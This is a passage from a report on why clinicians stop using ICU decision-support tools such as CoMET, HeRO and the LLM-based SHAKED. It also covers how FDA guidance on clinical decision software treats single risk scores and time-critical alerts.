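| Build the score into care | Nobody knew what to do about a score of 4 | Agreed on how large a rise should prompt a nurse to call someone |
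| Return after the launch | Use might fade | Held sessions twice in the first month, then monthly, then quarterly |

Staff misunderstood what the score predicts. In 2015, the axes were labelled with specific events, such as intubation, so when a patient at "high risk" of intubation did not need it, staff thought the software was wrong. But, as with HeRO, an event can still be unlikely even when the score indicates several times the average risk.

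The developers eventually relabelled the axes as instability, and staff in all disciplines liked the change. One charge nurse described checking on a patient whose respiratory instability was rising and finding a mucus plug, which the nurses could clear themselves. The new label fits how staff use the score, as a reason to go and check on the patient. It also makes the score harder to contest, because almost any very ill patient is unstable in some sense, whereas a prediction of intubation can turn out to be false.

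Some of the principles also conflict in practice. The display was supposed to cause little disruption, but using it added small, recurring tasks. Nurses in several units had to write the scores in their notes whenever they called a doctor about a change, and one cardiac ICU added a checkbox for the scores to its rounding checklist.

The evidence for the principles consists mainly of success stories, and their author owns stock in the company that makes CoMET. It includes no counts of how often staff looked at the display or what they did about high scores. Continued use is better evidence. The surgical ICU had used the system for six years, and the regional hospital extended it to two more units after a year. Hospitals rarely expand a system their staff dislike, although managers may have other reasons to do so.

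### Use over a shift

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an emergency department trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, that gives more exact figures on how use changes. Researchers followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel units of a large hospital. Doctors in one unit could use SHAKED, an advice tool built on several large language models, while the other unit worked as usual.

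Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events, but use still fell from 68% to 30%. The odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, five hours would reduce the odds from 2.1 (68% use) to 0.41 (29% use).

According to Yesil, the fall from 68% to 30% happened over the study period, so it could also reflect curiosity wearing off. The hourly figure is harder to explain that way. Yesil attributes it to fatigue, but the study measured hours on shift rather than fatigue itself. Later in a shift, the department may also be fuller, or more patients may already have a plan.

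Doctors were also more likely to use the tool for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98), which Yesil interprets as a preference for using it on complex decisions where help is most useful. If that is right, use may have fallen partly because doctors had learned when the tool was helpful.

For intensive care, the result is mainly a warning about tools that clinicians have to open. ICU doctors know most of their patients from the day before and settle much of the plan on the morning round, so they could use an advice tool less by the afternoon even if nobody was tired. A display on the wall or beside the vital signs takes no extra click, so tiredness may affect its use less.

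### Used without helping

Clinicians can use a tool often without it helping patients. In the SHAKED trial, the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.077). Staff on the cardiology ward moved sicker patients to beds with CoMET, but outcomes did not improve.

Logs can also misrepresent how clinicians use a tool. A ticked box on a rounding checklist shows that someone reported checking the scores, but not whether anyone thought about them. A glance at a wall monitor leaves no record. A doctor who overrides a drug alert may still order an extra blood test because of it, but the log will count that alert as a failure.

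Even a complete log would not show what staff would have done without the tool. A nurse who calls a doctor after a score rises might have called ten minutes later anyway. A randomised trial like HeRO's can estimate how much the tool changes what staff do if researchers compare calls, tests and treatments as well as deaths.

### Why clinicians stop using a tool, and whether either design would help

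No single tool can solve the problem of too many alerts. *Barriers to Adoption of a Child-Abuse Clinical Decision Support System* points out that the total number of alerts affects adoption, so a hospital has to review its systems together. A score that stays on the screen, like HeRO's, adds no interruptions unless it is given an alarm threshold. Its advantage is that staff can look at it when they choose, which would also be true of a table of ten values. A similar-case view might help staff reject a false alarm, but only after the alarm has interrupted them.

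Some tools tell clinicians nothing new. A hospital clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) said of the sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." The hospital trials suggested that a single number can still be informative if it draws on signals that people cannot see or reaches a doctor who has not read the data. A similar-case view is more likely to tell clinicians something new, because nobody at the bedside remembers what happened to the ten most similar infants of the past few years.

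Neither design gives clinicians an action to take when none exists. The hospitals that installed CoMET answered the nurses' question about a score of 4 by agreeing on a response, which they would have had to do with any display. Past patients' treatments could suggest options, but the plot does not show why doctors chose those treatments.

A single number's clearest advantage over a plot is that it fits more easily into clinicians' work. Clinicians interviewed about alert fatigue quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart for another reason. One wanted a single message when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend much of the day keeping track of that in their heads. A number can appear almost anywhere, including on a phone or in the chart where nurses record vital signs. A plot needs a larger screen and more time, so it fits better into preparation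 for the morning round.

Nurses may lack the time to use even a tool that fits their work well. *Barriers and facilitators for intensive care nurses in using clinical decision support* (2026) surveyed about 110 ICU nurses about software that checks whether two drugs can safely run through the same intravenous line. This software answers a question nurses already have, just before they act. Most (92%) considered decision support valuable for patients, but 31% at least partly agreed that they lacked the time to use it. These are opinions and may not reflect actual use.

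The remaining reason clinicians ignore tools is distrust. Vinnakota and colleagues cite earlier studies in which clinicians used rule-based tools less for more complex decisions, often because they trusted the tools less. A view of similar cases gives a sceptical doctor something to check, which a bare number does not. Distrust is therefore the problem this view is best suited to address, although nobody has shown that it leads clinicians to trust the right outputs.

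The CoMET installers built trust by reviewing patients who had deteriorated and pointing out that the score had risen hours before. This teaches staff that a high score can precede deterioration, but not how often a patient with a high score does not deteriorate. A fairer review would include every patient whose score had risen that week.

### What American regulation means for a single score

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats some decision support as a medical device, which can require clearance or approval before sale. Its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. It does not bind anyone, but it sets out how the agency interprets a 2016 law that exempts software from device regulation if it meets four conditions:

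1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors.
2. It works from medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood result.
3. It supports a professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

The FDA has become more lenient toward software that gives only one recommendation. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, reports that the 2022 guidance required software to offer more than one recommendation and that the new version no longer strictly rules out risk scores. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a score that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from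 weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

Software that gives the same score for the next 24 hours is still a regulated device. Software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care is also regulated, but the agency would not enforce the rules for software that estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. How an ICU tool is regulated therefore depends more on its time horizon and data than on whether its output is a single number.

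Most of the scores discussed here would count as devices. The FDA's examples of devices include sepsis alarms and software that uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration. The agency regards repeated readings as a pattern, so HeRO and CoMET would fail the first condition. The plot for preterm infants would also fail it if anyone sold the plot in the United States, because its vertical axis comes from monitor readings.

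An urgent alert would not be exempt even with a good explanation. The FDA holds that a clinician making a time-critical decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. This is close to the Toronto clinicians' objection to being shown similar cases in an emergency. The FDA's position dates back to at least 2022, when King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* listed time-critical use among the grounds for failing the third condition.

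Cooley criticises the agency for citing only a 2004 aeronautics paper to support its concern about automation bias. The simulations at Imperial College London now provide better evidence that the concern is justified. Most ICU doctors in them rejected unsafe advice, but some accepted it.

For decisions that can wait, the FDA's guidance favours something like the layered displays that clinicians asked for in interviews. It advises developers to avoid "information overload" by putting the most relevant information first and making further detail available. In one example, software for chronic lung disease compares a patient's daily steps with those of people of similar age and disease severity. The FDA accepts this comparison as part of the information that lets a clinician review the recommendation. Showing similar cases could therefore help a tool meet the fourth condition if the decision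 is not urgent.

These rules could lead developers who want to avoid regulation to predict events further ahead and leave out continuous signals. But an ICU score is most likely to detect something staff have missed when it uses those signals, so regulation is worth accepting for a tool that needs them.

Hospitals that build their own models may eventually face separate rules. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create a framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.
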